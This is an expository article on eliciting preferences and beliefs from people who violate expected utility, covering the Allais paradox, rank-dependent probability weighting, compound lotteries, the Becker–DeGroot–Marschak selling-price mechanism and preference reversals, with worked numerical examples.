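# Eliciting preferences and beliefs from agents who violate expected utility

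## What do elicitation schemes assume about the person answering?

Elicitation means finding out what people want or believe by asking them questions, usually with payments that depend on their answers. Economists elicit the price at which someone would sell a risky asset. Psychologists elicit how likely people think an event is, and firms and governments do the same with their expert advisers. Investigators cannot observe preferences or beliefs directly, so they infer them from the answers. The payment is meant to give people a reason to answer carefully and truthfully.

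But payment turns the answer into a gamble in almost every scheme in use. A person who names a minimum selling price for a lottery ticket then faces a randomly drawn offer. A person who makes forty choices in a laboratory often receives the result of only one, selected by the roll of a die. A person who puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent earns one sum if it rains and another if it stays dry. To infer the price, preference or belief from the answer, the investigator needs a theory of how people value gambles. If the theory is wrong, the inference can be wrong too, even if the person tried to answer honestly.

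Most schemes assume that people maximize expected utility, and many also assume that they care only about their average winnings. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) already reported general agreement that expected utility does not adequately describe individual choice. Anyone who pays for answers therefore has a practical reason to ask what they reveal when the theory fails. The question also matters in AI, where developers train some systems with reward models, which are learned functions that score answers or outcomes. Developers fit these models to human judgements by assuming a theory of how people choose.

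### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each, such as $100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. A sure sum counts as a lottery with a single outcome. Under expected utility, a person attaches a number u(x), the utility of x, to each outcome x, and values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

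The person chooses whichever of two lotteries has the higher average utility u. A person whose u is linear in money is risk neutral and looks only at average winnings, while one whose u flattens out as the sums grow is risk averse.

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the person finds just as good. For a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, a risk-neutral person's certainty equivalent is $50. Someone whose utility is the square root of money gets an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 from the toss, so their certainty equivalent is $25, which also has a utility of 5.

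A payment scheme is incentive compatible if the truthful answer is the best answer for the person giving it, so incentive compatibility depends on the person as well as the scheme. A proper scoring rule pays for a stated probability, and the expected payment is highest when that probability equals the person's true belief. The economist P. J. Healy discusses such rules in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides updated in March 2026. He describes them as incentive compatible for a risk-neutral expected-utility maximiser, and then shows how other attitudes to risk undermine the inference from the stated probability to the true belief.

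In a simplified version of Healy's example, an investigator offers a single choice between $75 for sure and a bet that pays $100 if some event happens. A risk-neutral person takes the bet if they think the event is more than 75 per cent likely. A person whose utility is the square root of the payoff takes it only if 10p exceeds √75, where p is the probability they assign to the event, so p must be above about 0.87. If this person thinks the event is 80 per cent likely, they will take the $75, and an investigator who assumes risk neutrality will wrongly conclude that they think it is less than 75 per cent likely.

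A curved u is a relatively manageable problem. Healy lists three usual remedies. Two go back to the statistician L. J. Savage, and are to make the payments so small that u is nearly straight over their range, or to reward the person with chances of winning a fixed prize instead of with money. The third is to estimate the person's attitude to risk separately and correct for it. But a risk-averse person can still maximise expected utility, and the harder cases are people whose choices no function u can fit.

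### The independence axiom and the Allais choices

Expected utility follows from a short list of conditions on preferences, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The person must be able to rank all lotteries consistently, and the ranking must have no sudden jumps. The condition that does most of the work is the independence axiom: if X is preferred to Y, then mixing each with the same third lottery Z in the same proportion leaves the preference unchanged. In symbols, for any α between 0 and 1,

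if X ≻ Y, then αX + (1−α)Z ≻ αY + (1−α)Z,

where αX + (1−α)Z is the lottery that gives each outcome the correspondingly averaged probability.

The usual argument for the independence axiom uses a coin toss. A person asks for X or Y, and gets what they asked for if the coin lands heads and Z if it lands tails. The request makes no difference if the coin lands tails, so it ought to depend only on which of X and Y is better.

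The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. It consists of two choices, one between A and B and one between C and D.

| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Most people in Allais's example take A over B and D over C. Many find both choices natural: why risk a certain million, and why quibble over one percentage point when the odds are long anyway? Yet no utility function permits the combination. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B means

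u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, and so 0.11u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅.

Choosing D over C means

0.90u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.89u₀ + 0.11u₁, and so 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.

The two conclusions contradict each other. The argument holds for any u, so neither extreme risk aversion nor an extreme dread of ending up with nothing can resolve the contradiction. The choices violate the independence axiom. A and B share an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, and replacing that shared part with an 89 per cent chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. The remaining 11 per cent is the same in both problems, so the axiom requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well.

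Tversky and Kahneman ran a version of this with 156 money managers, using the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index in place of stated probabilities. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The sure $25,000 was chosen by 68 per cent. When both options instead paid nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, 77 per cent chose the one with the $75,000 prize. Making both of these choices violates independence, and 53 per cent of the managers did so. Among 98 Stanford students who bet on a football game for $10 and $30, with one in ten of them actually paid, 46 per cent made the equivalent choices.

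So roughly half of these people violated the axiom in this way. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, later reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present each lottery as a plain list of probabilities. Some other designs tend to reverse it.

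A second violation, the common-ratio effect, has a similar record. In an example from Prelec (1998), *The Probability Weighting Function*, someone who prefers $100,000 for sure to a coin toss for $300,000 might also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. The smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one in both choices, so expected utility doesn't allow the preference to reverse. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2025), the same three reviewers re-examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that the size of the effect depended systematically on how the experimenters designed and ran the study.

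None of this rescues expected utility as a safe assumption. It does mean that a scheme's designer cannot count on everyone violating the theory in one standard way, any more than on everyone obeying it. (Whether the violations express real preferences or are slips that people would correct is a separate dispute.)

### Weighting probabilities by rank

A simple reading of the common pattern is that raising a probability from 0.99 to 1 matters more to people than raising it from 0.10 to 0.11, although each step is one percentage point. Psychologists and economists therefore began to build theories in which people transform probabilities before using them as weights.

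The early versions transformed the probability of each outcome separately, which leads to absurd results. Suppose a person gives every 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.19, values money linearly, and is offered a lottery with ten equally likely prizes of $91, $92, ..., $100. The ten weights add up to 1.9, so the person values the lottery at about $180 and would turn down a sure $100 for a ticket that can never pay more than $100.

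In 1982 the economist John Quiggin removed the absurdity by transforming cumulative probabilities instead of individual ones, as Abdellaoui (2002) explains in *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem*. The resulting theory is called rank-dependent utility. In 1987 Menahem Yaari developed a version in which value is linear in money and the probability weights account for all of a person's attitude to risk.

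The theory ranks the outcomes from worst to best and applies a probability weighting function w to the chance of getting at least a given outcome, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. For three outcomes x₁ < x₂ < x₃, the value of the lottery is

V = u(x₁) + w(p₂ + p₃)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + w(p₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

The person is sure to get at least x₁, and weights each step up to the next better outcome by w of the chance of doing at least that well. Collecting the terms for each outcome gives its decision weight, which is w of the chance of doing at least that well minus w of the chance of doing strictly better. These weights add up to 1, so the ten-prize ticket is worth between $91 and $100, as it should be. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

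Abdellaoui shows what the Allais pattern implies about w. Set u₀ = 0. Choosing A over B then means

[1 − w(0.99)]·u₁ > w(0.10)·(u₅ − u₁),

and choosing D over C means

w(0.10)·(u₅ − u₁) > [w(0.11) − w(0.10)]·u₁.

The two inequalities share the same middle term, so 1 − w(0.99) must be larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10). The informal reading of the paradox therefore follows from the choices.

Tversky and Kahneman supplied the weighting function that most later worked examples use. For lotteries without losses their cumulative prospect theory has the rank-dependent form, and they fitted

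w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

to the choices of 25 graduate students between lotteries and sure sums. The median γ for gains was 0.61. This gives w(0.1) = 0.19, w(0.5) = 0.42, w(0.9) = 0.71 and w(0.99) = 0.91. Small chances get more weight than their probability and large chances get less. Prelec, summarising several estimates, puts the crossing point at about one third.

The raw answers show the same pattern. The median student valued a 1 per cent chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payout, but valued a 90 per cent chance of $200 at only $131, below its average payout of $180.

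These weights can produce the Allais pattern. Let $5 million have 1.3 times the utility of $1 million, so that u₀ = 0, u₁ = 1 and u₅ = 1.3. To three decimals w(0.10) is 0.186, w(0.11) is 0.195 and w(0.99) is 0.912. Then:

- A is worth 1.
- B is worth 0.912 + 0.3 × 0.186 = 0.968, so the person takes A.
- C is worth 0.195.
- D is worth 1.3 × 0.186 = 0.242, so the person takes D.

An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B, with an expected utility of 1.02 against 1, and D, with 0.13 against 0.11. The decision weights cause the difference, and most of it comes from the 1 per cent chance of nothing in lottery B, which has a weight of 0.088, almost nine times its probability.

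The example depends quite a lot on the figure of 1.3. With these weights, the pattern appears when the ratio u₅/u₁ is between about 1.05 and 1.47, so for this person the second to fifth millions must add rather little value compared with the first. Tversky and Kahneman's median utility function, a power of money with exponent 0.88, would put the ratio above 4, and a person with that function would take B. But they estimated it from gambles of at most $400, so we should not expect it to hold for millions.

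The value of w(0.99) is also less certain than its three decimals suggest. Tversky and Kahneman vouched for their formula between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. Their median student valued a 99 per cent chance of $200 at $188, which suggests a weight nearer 0.95 than 0.91. Prelec's alternative formula, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), also gives 0.95 at p = 0.99 if a is 0.65, one of the values Prelec plots. With a weight of 0.95, the upper limit on the ratio falls to a little under 1.3. The pattern still occurs, but over a narrower range of ratios, and the example above would fall just outside it. It is perhaps unsurprising, then, that experimenters can make the paradox appear or disappear by changing the prizes.

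Probability weights affect elicitation even when the stakes are modest. In the earlier choice between $75 and a bet that pays $100 if an event happens, suppose a person has linear utility for money, weights probabilities with γ = 0.61, and treats a believed chance like a stated one. The bet is worth 100·w(p) to this person, which exceeds $75 only when p is above about 0.93, so they can think the event 90 per cent likely and still refuse the bet. Shrinking the stakes, the standard remedy for curved utility, doesn't help here because w acts on the probability whatever the size of the prize.

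### Lotteries whose prizes are lotteries

Many elicitation schemes involve chance twice. A die picks one of the forty questions, and then the investigator plays out the lottery that the person chose in that question. This is a compound lottery, a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. To predict how someone will answer, an investigator needs to know how the person values the two stages together, which the rank-dependent formula does not determine without an added assumption.

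Elicitation schemes can draw on two assumptions about the person answering, reduction and compound independence. Reduction means that the person treats a compound lottery as equal to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. For example, they treat a coin toss for a ticket that wins half the time as a 25 per cent chance of winning. Compound independence means that replacing one prize in a compound lottery with one the person prefers always makes the whole lottery better for them. Other papers call this property monotonicity or isolation.

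Together, these two assumptions imply the independence axiom, though both look harmless. The proof takes three lines. Let [α: X; 1−α: Z] be the compound lottery that gives ticket X with probability α and ticket Z otherwise, and suppose the person prefers X to Y.

1. By compound independence, [α: X; 1−α: Z] is better than [α: Y; 1−α: Z].
2. By reduction, [α: X; 1−α: Z] is exactly as good as αX + (1−α)Z, and [α: Y; 1−α: Z] is exactly as good as αY + (1−α)Z.
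3. Therefore αX + (1−α)Z is better than αY + (1−α)Z, which is the independence axiom.

The coin argument for independence relied implicitly on both assumptions. Treating the mixture as a coin toss followed by a ticket assumes reduction, and judging the tickets one at a time assumes compound independence.

Uzi Segal's *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (1990) showed that reduction and compound independence, together with continuity, imply expected utility, while either one alone is compatible with any preferences over simple lotteries. Any ranking of one-stage lotteries, including one that shows the Allais pattern, can be extended to compound lotteries while keeping reduction by multiplying the probabilities through and applying the ranking to the result. An extension that keeps compound independence instead replaces each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent and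 applies the ranking to the resulting one-stage lottery.

So a person who violates independence, but whose preferences are otherwise consistent, must violate reduction or compound independence, and an investigator cannot tell which from choices between one-stage lotteries. Two people may both choose A over B and D over C, yet choose quite differently between two-stage lotteries.

The Allais choices make a good test case when split into stages. With probability 0.89 the person receives a fixed consolation, and with probability 0.11 they receive a ticket of their choice, either for $1 million outright or for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The final probabilities are those of A and B if the consolation is $1 million, and those of C and D if it is nothing.

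Someone with the weights and utilities of the worked example who satisfies compound independence values the ticket for $5 million at 1.3 × w(10/11) = 1.3 × 0.724 = 0.94. That is less than 1, the value of a ticket for the outright million, so this person asks for the million whatever the consolation is. The Allais pattern therefore disappears when the choices are presented in two stages, although the same person takes D over C when both appear as plain lists of probabilities. Someone with the same weights and utilities who satisfies reduction sees no difference between the two presentations, and still asks for the million in one problem and the $5 million ticket in the other.

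The review by Blavatskyy and colleagues offers some evidence about which kind of person is common. They found the Allais pattern more likely when experimenters show lotteries as probability distributions than when they show them in compound form, which is how people who satisfy compound independence but fail reduction would behave. This is not proof, since the compound form also makes the shared 89 per cent easy to see, and that may simply make it easier to ignore. But in Segal's reading of the earlier evidence, too, people do not always reduce compound lotteries but do seem to satisfy compound independence.

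Whether paying for one randomly chosen question encourages honest answers depends on how a person evaluates compound lotteries. If a die picks one of forty choices for payment, a person who satisfies compound independence should answer each question as if it were the only one, because choosing a better lottery in any question improves the experiment as a whole. Such a person can violate expected utility as strongly as Allais's subjects did and still answer honestly. The scheme does not guarantee honest answers from a person who reduces the whole experiment to a single lottery and violates independence.

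Schemes that pay in chances of winning a prize can rely on the opposite assumption. The stated probability sets one chance of winning if the event happens and another if it does not, and the truthful statement is best only if the person combines the two into one overall chance. In his slides, Healy proves that one standard family of these payments is incentive compatible in all its versions exactly when the person combines chances in this way, a form of reduction that mixes the person's own belief with stated odds. If Segal was right about which axiom people tend to break, paying for one random choice is better justified than using this family of payments.

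## Does a stated selling price reveal what a gamble is worth to someone?

The simplest way to find someone's certainty equivalent for a gamble is to give them the gamble and ask for the lowest price at which they would sell it. In an ordinary sale this invites bargaining: a seller who would accept $3 asks for $5 and hopes. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes the reason to bargain, because the stated price determines whether a sale takes place but not how much the seller receives. The BDM mechanism, named after their initials, has four steps:

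1. The person receives a gamble, which they may keep and play out.
2. They state a minimum selling price, s.
3. A random device draws an offer, r.
4. If r is at least s, they sell the gamble and receive the whole of r. If r is below s, they play the gamble.

In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) give a short proof that an expected-utility maximiser will state the certainty equivalent, v. They compare stating v with stating some lower price, a.

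- If the offer is below a, the person plays the gamble either way.
- If the offer is v or more, the person receives r either way.
- If the offer is at least a but below v, the person who stated v plays the gamble, and the person who stated a receives r. Since r is less than v, the gamble is better than r.

So the two statements produce lotteries that differ only when the offer falls between a and v, where stating v gives the better result. By the independence axiom, the lottery with the better part is better as a whole. This is the only step that uses the axiom. A similar argument rules out overstating, since a price above v makes the person keep the gamble in some cases where they would prefer the offer.

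Calculus gives the same answer. Let U be the expected utility of the gamble, F(s) the chance of an offer below s, and f the density of offers. Stating s is worth

F(s)·U + ∫ u(r)f(r) dr, with the integral running over offers from s upwards.

The derivative with respect to s is f(s)·[U − u(s)], which is zero when u(s) = U, that is, when s is the certainty equivalent. The best price does not depend on the distribution of offers, although the distribution affects how much expected utility the seller loses by stating a different price.

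### What Karni and Safra proved

Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, asked what happens without the independence axiom. They considered people who can rank all lotteries consistently and without sudden jumps, prefer a higher chance of a better outcome, and treat the whole procedure as one lottery (reduction). Rank-dependent utility with reduction fits this description, as do several other theories designed to accommodate the Allais choices.

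For this class, Karni and Safra proved that the mechanism elicits certainty equivalents if and only if a function that is linear in the probabilities can represent the person's preferences. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, but the rank-dependent formula is not unless w(p) = p. The "only if" half was new, and Loomes and colleagues restate it as saying that if preferences in the class violate independence, the person's best selling prices put some pair of lotteries in the wrong order.

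A stripped-down mechanism with only two possible offers shows where the axiom is needed. Suppose the device offers r with probability α and otherwise some much larger sum z, which the person will certainly accept. Setting the price above or below r then amounts to a choice between

αX + (1−α)z and αr + (1−α)z,

where X is the gamble. An honest answer requires the person to pick the first whenever they prefer X to r, whatever α and z are. This is the independence axiom applied to X, r and z. People who make the Allais choices can prefer X to r on its own and yet prefer the mixture containing r, or the other way round.

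### A gamble worth $2.50 and a price of $3.82

Suppose someone is selling a gamble that pays $10 or nothing at even odds, and every offer between $0 and $10 is equally likely. The seller has linear utility for money and the weighting function w(p) = p², and treats a multi-stage gamble as equivalent to the single-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities.

The certainty equivalent is 10 × w(0.5) = 10 × 0.25 = $2.50. To find the best stated price we need the chance of ending up with at least x dollars after stating s. The gamble comes into play with probability s/10, and pays nothing half the time. So the chance of getting at least x is

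- 1 − s/20, if x is between 0 and s;
- 1 − x/10 + s/20, if x is between s and 10.

With linear utility, the rank-dependent value of a lottery is the sum of w(chance of at least x) over all the small steps in x. Squaring the two chances and adding up gives

V(s) = s(1 − s/20)² + ∫ (1 − x/10 + s/20)² dx, with the integral running from s to 10.

Writing t for s/20 turns this into

V = 20t(1 − t)² + (10/3)[(1 − t)³ − t³],

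and the derivative with respect to t is 10(1 − 6t + 4t²). Setting it to zero gives t = (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.191, so the best price is about $3.82. (The other root would put s above $26.)

The person values the whole procedure at $4.14 if they state their true certainty equivalent of $2.50, and at $4.24 if they state $3.82. Even if they state $5, the gamble's average payout, they value the procedure at $4.17, slightly more than if they state the truth.

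This person asks for much more than the gamble is worth to them because their outcome under the mechanism is already uncertain. When they compare the gamble with a sure sum, choosing the gamble means giving up certainty, which w(p) = p² penalises heavily. Each dollar given up has a weight of 1 − w(0.5) = 0.75 and each dollar gained has a weight of 0.25, a ratio of three to one, so the break-even price is 10/(1 + 3) = $2.50. Within the mechanism, someone who has stated $3.82 already has a 19 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, and a small increase in that chance matters less to them than an equal increase from zero would. A dollar given up then has only about 1.62 times the weight of a dollar gained, which raises the break-even price to 10/(1 + 1.62) = $3.82.

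The result changes if the same person satisfies compound independence instead of reduction. They see the mechanism as a draw among many tickets, one for each possible offer. The stated price determines whether each ticket gives them the offer or the gamble. They prefer the gamble to any offer below $2.50 and any offer above $2.50 to the gamble. Improving any one ticket improves the whole draw, so the best price to state is $2.50. With each gamble replaced by its certainty equivalent, stating $2.50 is worth $3.91 and stating $3.82 is worth $3.79. The investigator could not learn which price to expect by first testing the person on one-stage lotteries.

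The theorem does not establish how large the error is, and it can be small. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function (γ = 0.61) and linear utility, the certainty equivalent of the same gamble is $4.21, and the best price under reduction is about $4.09. The incentive to misstate can also be weak. The person with w(p) = p² gains only 10 cents by stating $3.82 instead of $2.50, and has to work out the procedure as a single lottery to discover this. Showing that someone would gain from a misstatement does not show that people misstate prices for that reason.

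### Preference reversals

Karni and Safra had in mind a puzzle from experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. Participants priced two bets and also chose between them. The P-bet offers a good chance of a modest prize, such as a 60 per cent chance of £8. The $-bet offers a smaller chance of a larger prize, such as a 30 per cent chance of £18. Many participants chose the P-bet but put a strictly higher price on the $-bet. The reverse was rare.

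Economists were sceptical. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, wrote that they designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Grether and Plott at first expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate the pattern or at least greatly reduce it. It persisted, and many later experimenters easily reproduced it.

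The pattern seemed to violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Suppose someone finds the $-bet exactly as good as $9 and the P-bet exactly as good as $5. If they prefer more money to less and their preferences are transitive, they must prefer the $-bet, yet they choose the P-bet. Transitivity is more basic than expected utility, since almost every theory of rational choice requires it, including the theories built to accommodate the Allais paradox.

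But the argument holds only if the stated prices are certainty equivalents, and many of the experimenters had obtained the prices with the BDM mechanism. Karni and Safra showed that someone with transitive, rank-dependent preferences could produce a reversal by stating whatever price is best for them on each bet. The person in the worked example does so with the following two bets, when offers again run from $0 to $10.

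| Bet | Certainty equivalent | Best stated price under reduction |
|---|---|---|
| $4 with probability 0.8 | $2.56 | $3.17 |
| $10 with probability 0.5 | $2.50 | $3.82 |

This person slightly prefers the safer bet and would choose it over the riskier one, but would set a price 65 cents higher on the riskier bet. An investigator who assumed that each price was what the bet was worth to the person would conclude that the person's preferences are intransitive, when only the independence axiom has failed.

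The theorem does not explain why reversals nearly always go in the same direction. Karni and Safra (1987) gave a numerical example of a reversal in the usual direction, and in *Rank-Dependent Probabilities* (1990) they proposed a shape for the weighting function that is consistent with the asymmetry.

A year after the theorem, Uzi Segal offered a rival explanation in *Does the Preference Reversal Phenomenon Necessarily Contradict the Independence Axiom?* (1988). He also attributed preference reversals to the mechanism, but dropped the reduction axiom. As Loomes and colleagues describe his account, the person divides the procedure into two stages. The first determines whether the offer is below the stated price. If it is, they play the gamble; if not, a second lottery determines the exact offer. The person replaces the gamble and the second lottery with their certainty equivalents, then applies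 non-expected-utility preferences to the first-stage lottery that remains. Segal gave a numerical example in which such a person prefers the P-bet but states a higher price for the $-bet.

The earlier result that compound independence leads to an honest price depends on where the person draws the line between the stages, so this kind of replacement can satisfy compound independence without leading to an honest price. If the person treats every possible offer as a separate prize, they can improve the prizes one at a time, and the honest price is best. If they bundle all the acceptable offers into one lottery, changing the price alters both the contents of the bundle and its probability, and compound independence is no longer enough to show that the honest price is best.

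For w(p) = p², the bundling makes no difference, because squaring a product gives the same result as multiplying the squares, and the best price remains $2.50. But someone with linear utility and Tversky and Kahneman's weights, who values the even chance of $10 at $4.21, would do best to state about $6.50 under Segal's staging, compared with $4.09 under reduction. So knowing a person's utilities and decision weights still doesn't tell us whether the mechanism will produce a price that is too high, too low or right.

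### Reversals without random offers

Karni and Safra's explanation and Segal's both depend on the random offer. If someone prices a bet and no offer will be drawn, there is no larger lottery for them to reduce or divide into stages. Yet, as Loomes and colleagues point out, the first two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 experiments produced reversals without tying answers to payments.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested for reversals in two large samples. One sample answered hypothetically, and the other was paid, but without the BDM mechanism. At the end of a paid session, the experimenters drew a pair of bets at random. The participant then played either the bet they had chosen directly or the bet they had priced higher, each with probability one half, so the prices affected the payment only through their order. Reversals were frequent in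 both samples, with no systematic difference between them.

The payment scheme leaves a small gap, because someone who satisfies reduction and likes randomising might choose one bet and price the other higher to get a half-and-half mixture of the two. But choosing the $-bet and pricing the P-bet higher produces the same mixture as the reverse, so a taste for mixtures gives no reason to favour the usual direction.

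To find out which answers caused the reversals, Tversky and colleagues also had people choose between the bets and sure sums. Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the $-bet at $9 and the P-bet at $5. If they would rather have $7 for sure than the $-bet, the $9 price was too high, judged by their own choices. If they instead prefer the $-bet to $7, and $7 to the P-bet, their choices form a cycle. Most reversals came from overpricing the $-bet. Underpricing the P-bet also contributed, and intransitivity accounted for perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the effect, in Loomes and Pogrebna's summary.

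Tversky and colleagues explained the overpricing by what they call scale compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to the payoffs when they answer in money than when they choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested a similar mechanism, in which a seller may start from the top prize and adjust downwards for the chance of not winning it. If the adjustment is too small, the seller will price the bet with the bigger prize too high. This account does not involve compound lotteries.

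Loomes and Pogrebna object that when only the order of the prices affects payment, people have no reason to get the amounts right, so it is risky to call a bet overpriced or underpriced on that evidence. This somewhat weakens the claim that people misprice bets, but it doesn't restore the explanation based on random offers, because the order of the prices did affect payment and still contradicted the choices. Cox and Epstein (1989), in *Preference Reversals Without the Independence Axiom*, also avoided relying on independence. They compared how people ranked the same two bets in a single choice and in two valuation tasks, and a substantial proportion of the responses were contradictory.

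### Cycles in pure choices

Loomes and colleagues instead removed the prices. They reasoned that if intransitive preferences cause reversals, cycles should appear among choices alone, with no selling prices that a mechanism could distort. They used regret theory to predict the direction of the cycles. In this theory, people compare what they get with what the other option would have given them in the same circumstances, and they are disproportionately averse to large regrets. Such people can prefer the P-bet to the $-bet, a sure sum to the P-bet, and the $-bet to the sure sum. Their certainty equivalent is then above the sure sum for the $-bet and below it for the P-bet, so they show a standard preference reversal even if they state both prices truthfully.

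The experiment had 200 participants, who each answered twenty questions. Fifteen of the questions came from five triples of options. In one triple, the options were £18 with probability 0.3, £8 with probability 0.6 and £4 for certain. Participants could read all the questions first and revise their answers, and a twenty-sided die selected the question they were paid for. The economist Charles Holt had argued in 1986 that paying for one random question could cause reversals among people who violate independence. The design also addresses this possibility, because someone who reduces the whole experiment to one lottery gets the same lottery from a cycle in either direction and so has no reason to prefer one direction to the other.

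Of the 100 people who faced this triple, 16 made the predicted cycle and 2 made the opposite one. Over the whole experiment, 98 participants made cycles only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction, 11 in both, and 72 in neither. If the two directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as 98 to 19 would have a probability of less than one in ten trillion.

So cyclical preferences appear to account for some preference reversals, but not a large share. Between 14 and 29 per cent of the responses to each triple were cyclical. Loomes and Pogrebna note a later suggestion that random error could have generated even this pattern, if the errors interact with people's underlying preferences in the right way. (Loomes co-wrote both studies.) They also point out that Tversky and colleagues used a small set of fixed sums, which could miss a cycle that occurs only within a narrow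 range of values for a given person, so the estimate of 5 to 10 per cent might be too low.

In their own two experiments, Loomes and Pogrebna addressed both problems by asking people to make the same choices several times. From repeated choices between a bet and a range of sure sums, they could infer the sum at which a person was equally likely to choose the bet or the sum. With these inferred certainty equivalents, reversals largely disappeared, and the few that remained were small. When the same people stated values under a standard incentive-compatible mechanism, the usual pattern of reversals was strong again, and they valued both sorts of bet more highly than their choices implied.

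Taken alone, that result would fit Karni and Safra's theory quite well, since the theory also predicts orderly choices and distorted prices, and the person in the worked example overprices both bets. The strongest evidence against it as a general explanation is that reversals also occur without any random offer. The theory also predicts that the stated price should depend on the range of offers, which could distinguish it from expected utility. If offers run from $0 to $20 instead of from $0 to $10, the person who has w(p) = p² and reduces compound lotteries should raise their price for the even chance of $10 from $3.82 to about $4.59, whereas an expected-utility maximiser should not change theirs. By 1990 economists had worked out a set of such tests, including one that would recover both the utility function and the weighting function of a rank-dependent person. A shift in price alone would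 be weak evidence for the theory, though, because a person who takes the highest possible offer as a starting point would also raise their price.

### When the worth is already known

People may simply misunderstand the procedure. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested this by using the mechanism to measure a preference they already knew. They gave participants a card redeemable for $2. The experiment failed to recover that value, and they attributed the failure to participants who mistook the rules for those of a different game.

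This test is useful here because the card involves no risk. If a person holding it states $2, they receive the larger of $2 and the offer, and no other price ever gives them more. Weighting probabilities doesn't make this harder to see, and it doesn't matter whether the person satisfies reduction. A wrong price for the card therefore cannot result from a failure of the independence axiom.

Cason and Plott proposed that the mistake is treating the mechanism as a first-price auction, in which sellers receive the price they name. Under those rules, a seller would gain by asking for more than the card is worth. With a $2 card and offers evenly spread from $0 to $10, a risk-neutral seller who believed this would choose the price s that maximises s(1 − s/10) + 2s/10, which is $6. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*,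 broadly replicated the original results, but their further tests did not fit the auction explanation, and they concluded that other misunderstandings must also be involved.

It is less clear that such confusion causes preference reversals. A risk-neutral seller who mistakes the mechanism for a first-price auction will ask for (10 + v)/2 when the gamble is worth v to them. This price is too high but still rises with v, so the mistake would inflate every price without changing how the gambles are ranked. It does explain how prices can be badly wrong even when the theory of the mechanism is correct.

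### What follows for using selling prices

The theorem therefore explains the results of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments rather poorly. People reverse their preferences even when there is no mechanism to misreport to, and when there is one, they often make errors that no preferences over lotteries would justify. In a 1984 working paper, *"Preference Reversal" and the Theory of Choice Under Risk*, Karni and Safra claimed that no experiment could overcome the difficulty. In the published article, they made a narrower claim about a general class of experiments. Loomes and colleagues' test for cycles shows that an experimenter can learn something about transitivity without assuming independence.

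But the theorem was also a result about measurement, and that part still holds even though the psychological explanation failed. Experimenters often call the BDM mechanism incentive compatible without qualification. The proof covers expected-utility maximisers, and also people who violate expected utility if they satisfy compound independence and treat each possible offer as a separate prize. For anyone else, a careful and fully informed answer can differ from the certainty equivalent, and better instructions or larger stakes will not necessarily close the gap. Larger stakes could even widen it, because they give a person who reduces compound lotteries more reason to work out the advantageous price.

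The difficulty is most serious when an investigator uses selling prices to study departures from expected utility. Suppose the investigator estimates the weighting function of the person with w(p) = p² by asking for a price for the even chance of $10. With linear utility, the price divided by 10 should equal w(0.5). The person states $3.82, so the investigator records a weight of 0.38 when the true one is 0.25. The estimate correctly shows that the person underweights even odds, but it misses more than half of the effect because the method depends on the axiom whose failure it is supposed to measure. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates do not have this problem, since they came from choices rather than selling prices. But choices have their own problem when an experimenter asks for many of them and pays for only one.

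## When does paying for one randomly drawn choice keep every choice honest?

Testing one person for the Allais pattern takes two choices, and estimating a whole weighting function can take dozens. If the experimenter pays for all of them, the person is choosing a bundle, and the best bundle need not contain the best item from each question. Suppose one question offers a left shoe or a chocolate bar, and another offers a right shoe or a bag of nuts. Someone who faces only one of these questions takes the food, because a single shoe is useless, but someone who faces both and is paid for both may well take the shoes.

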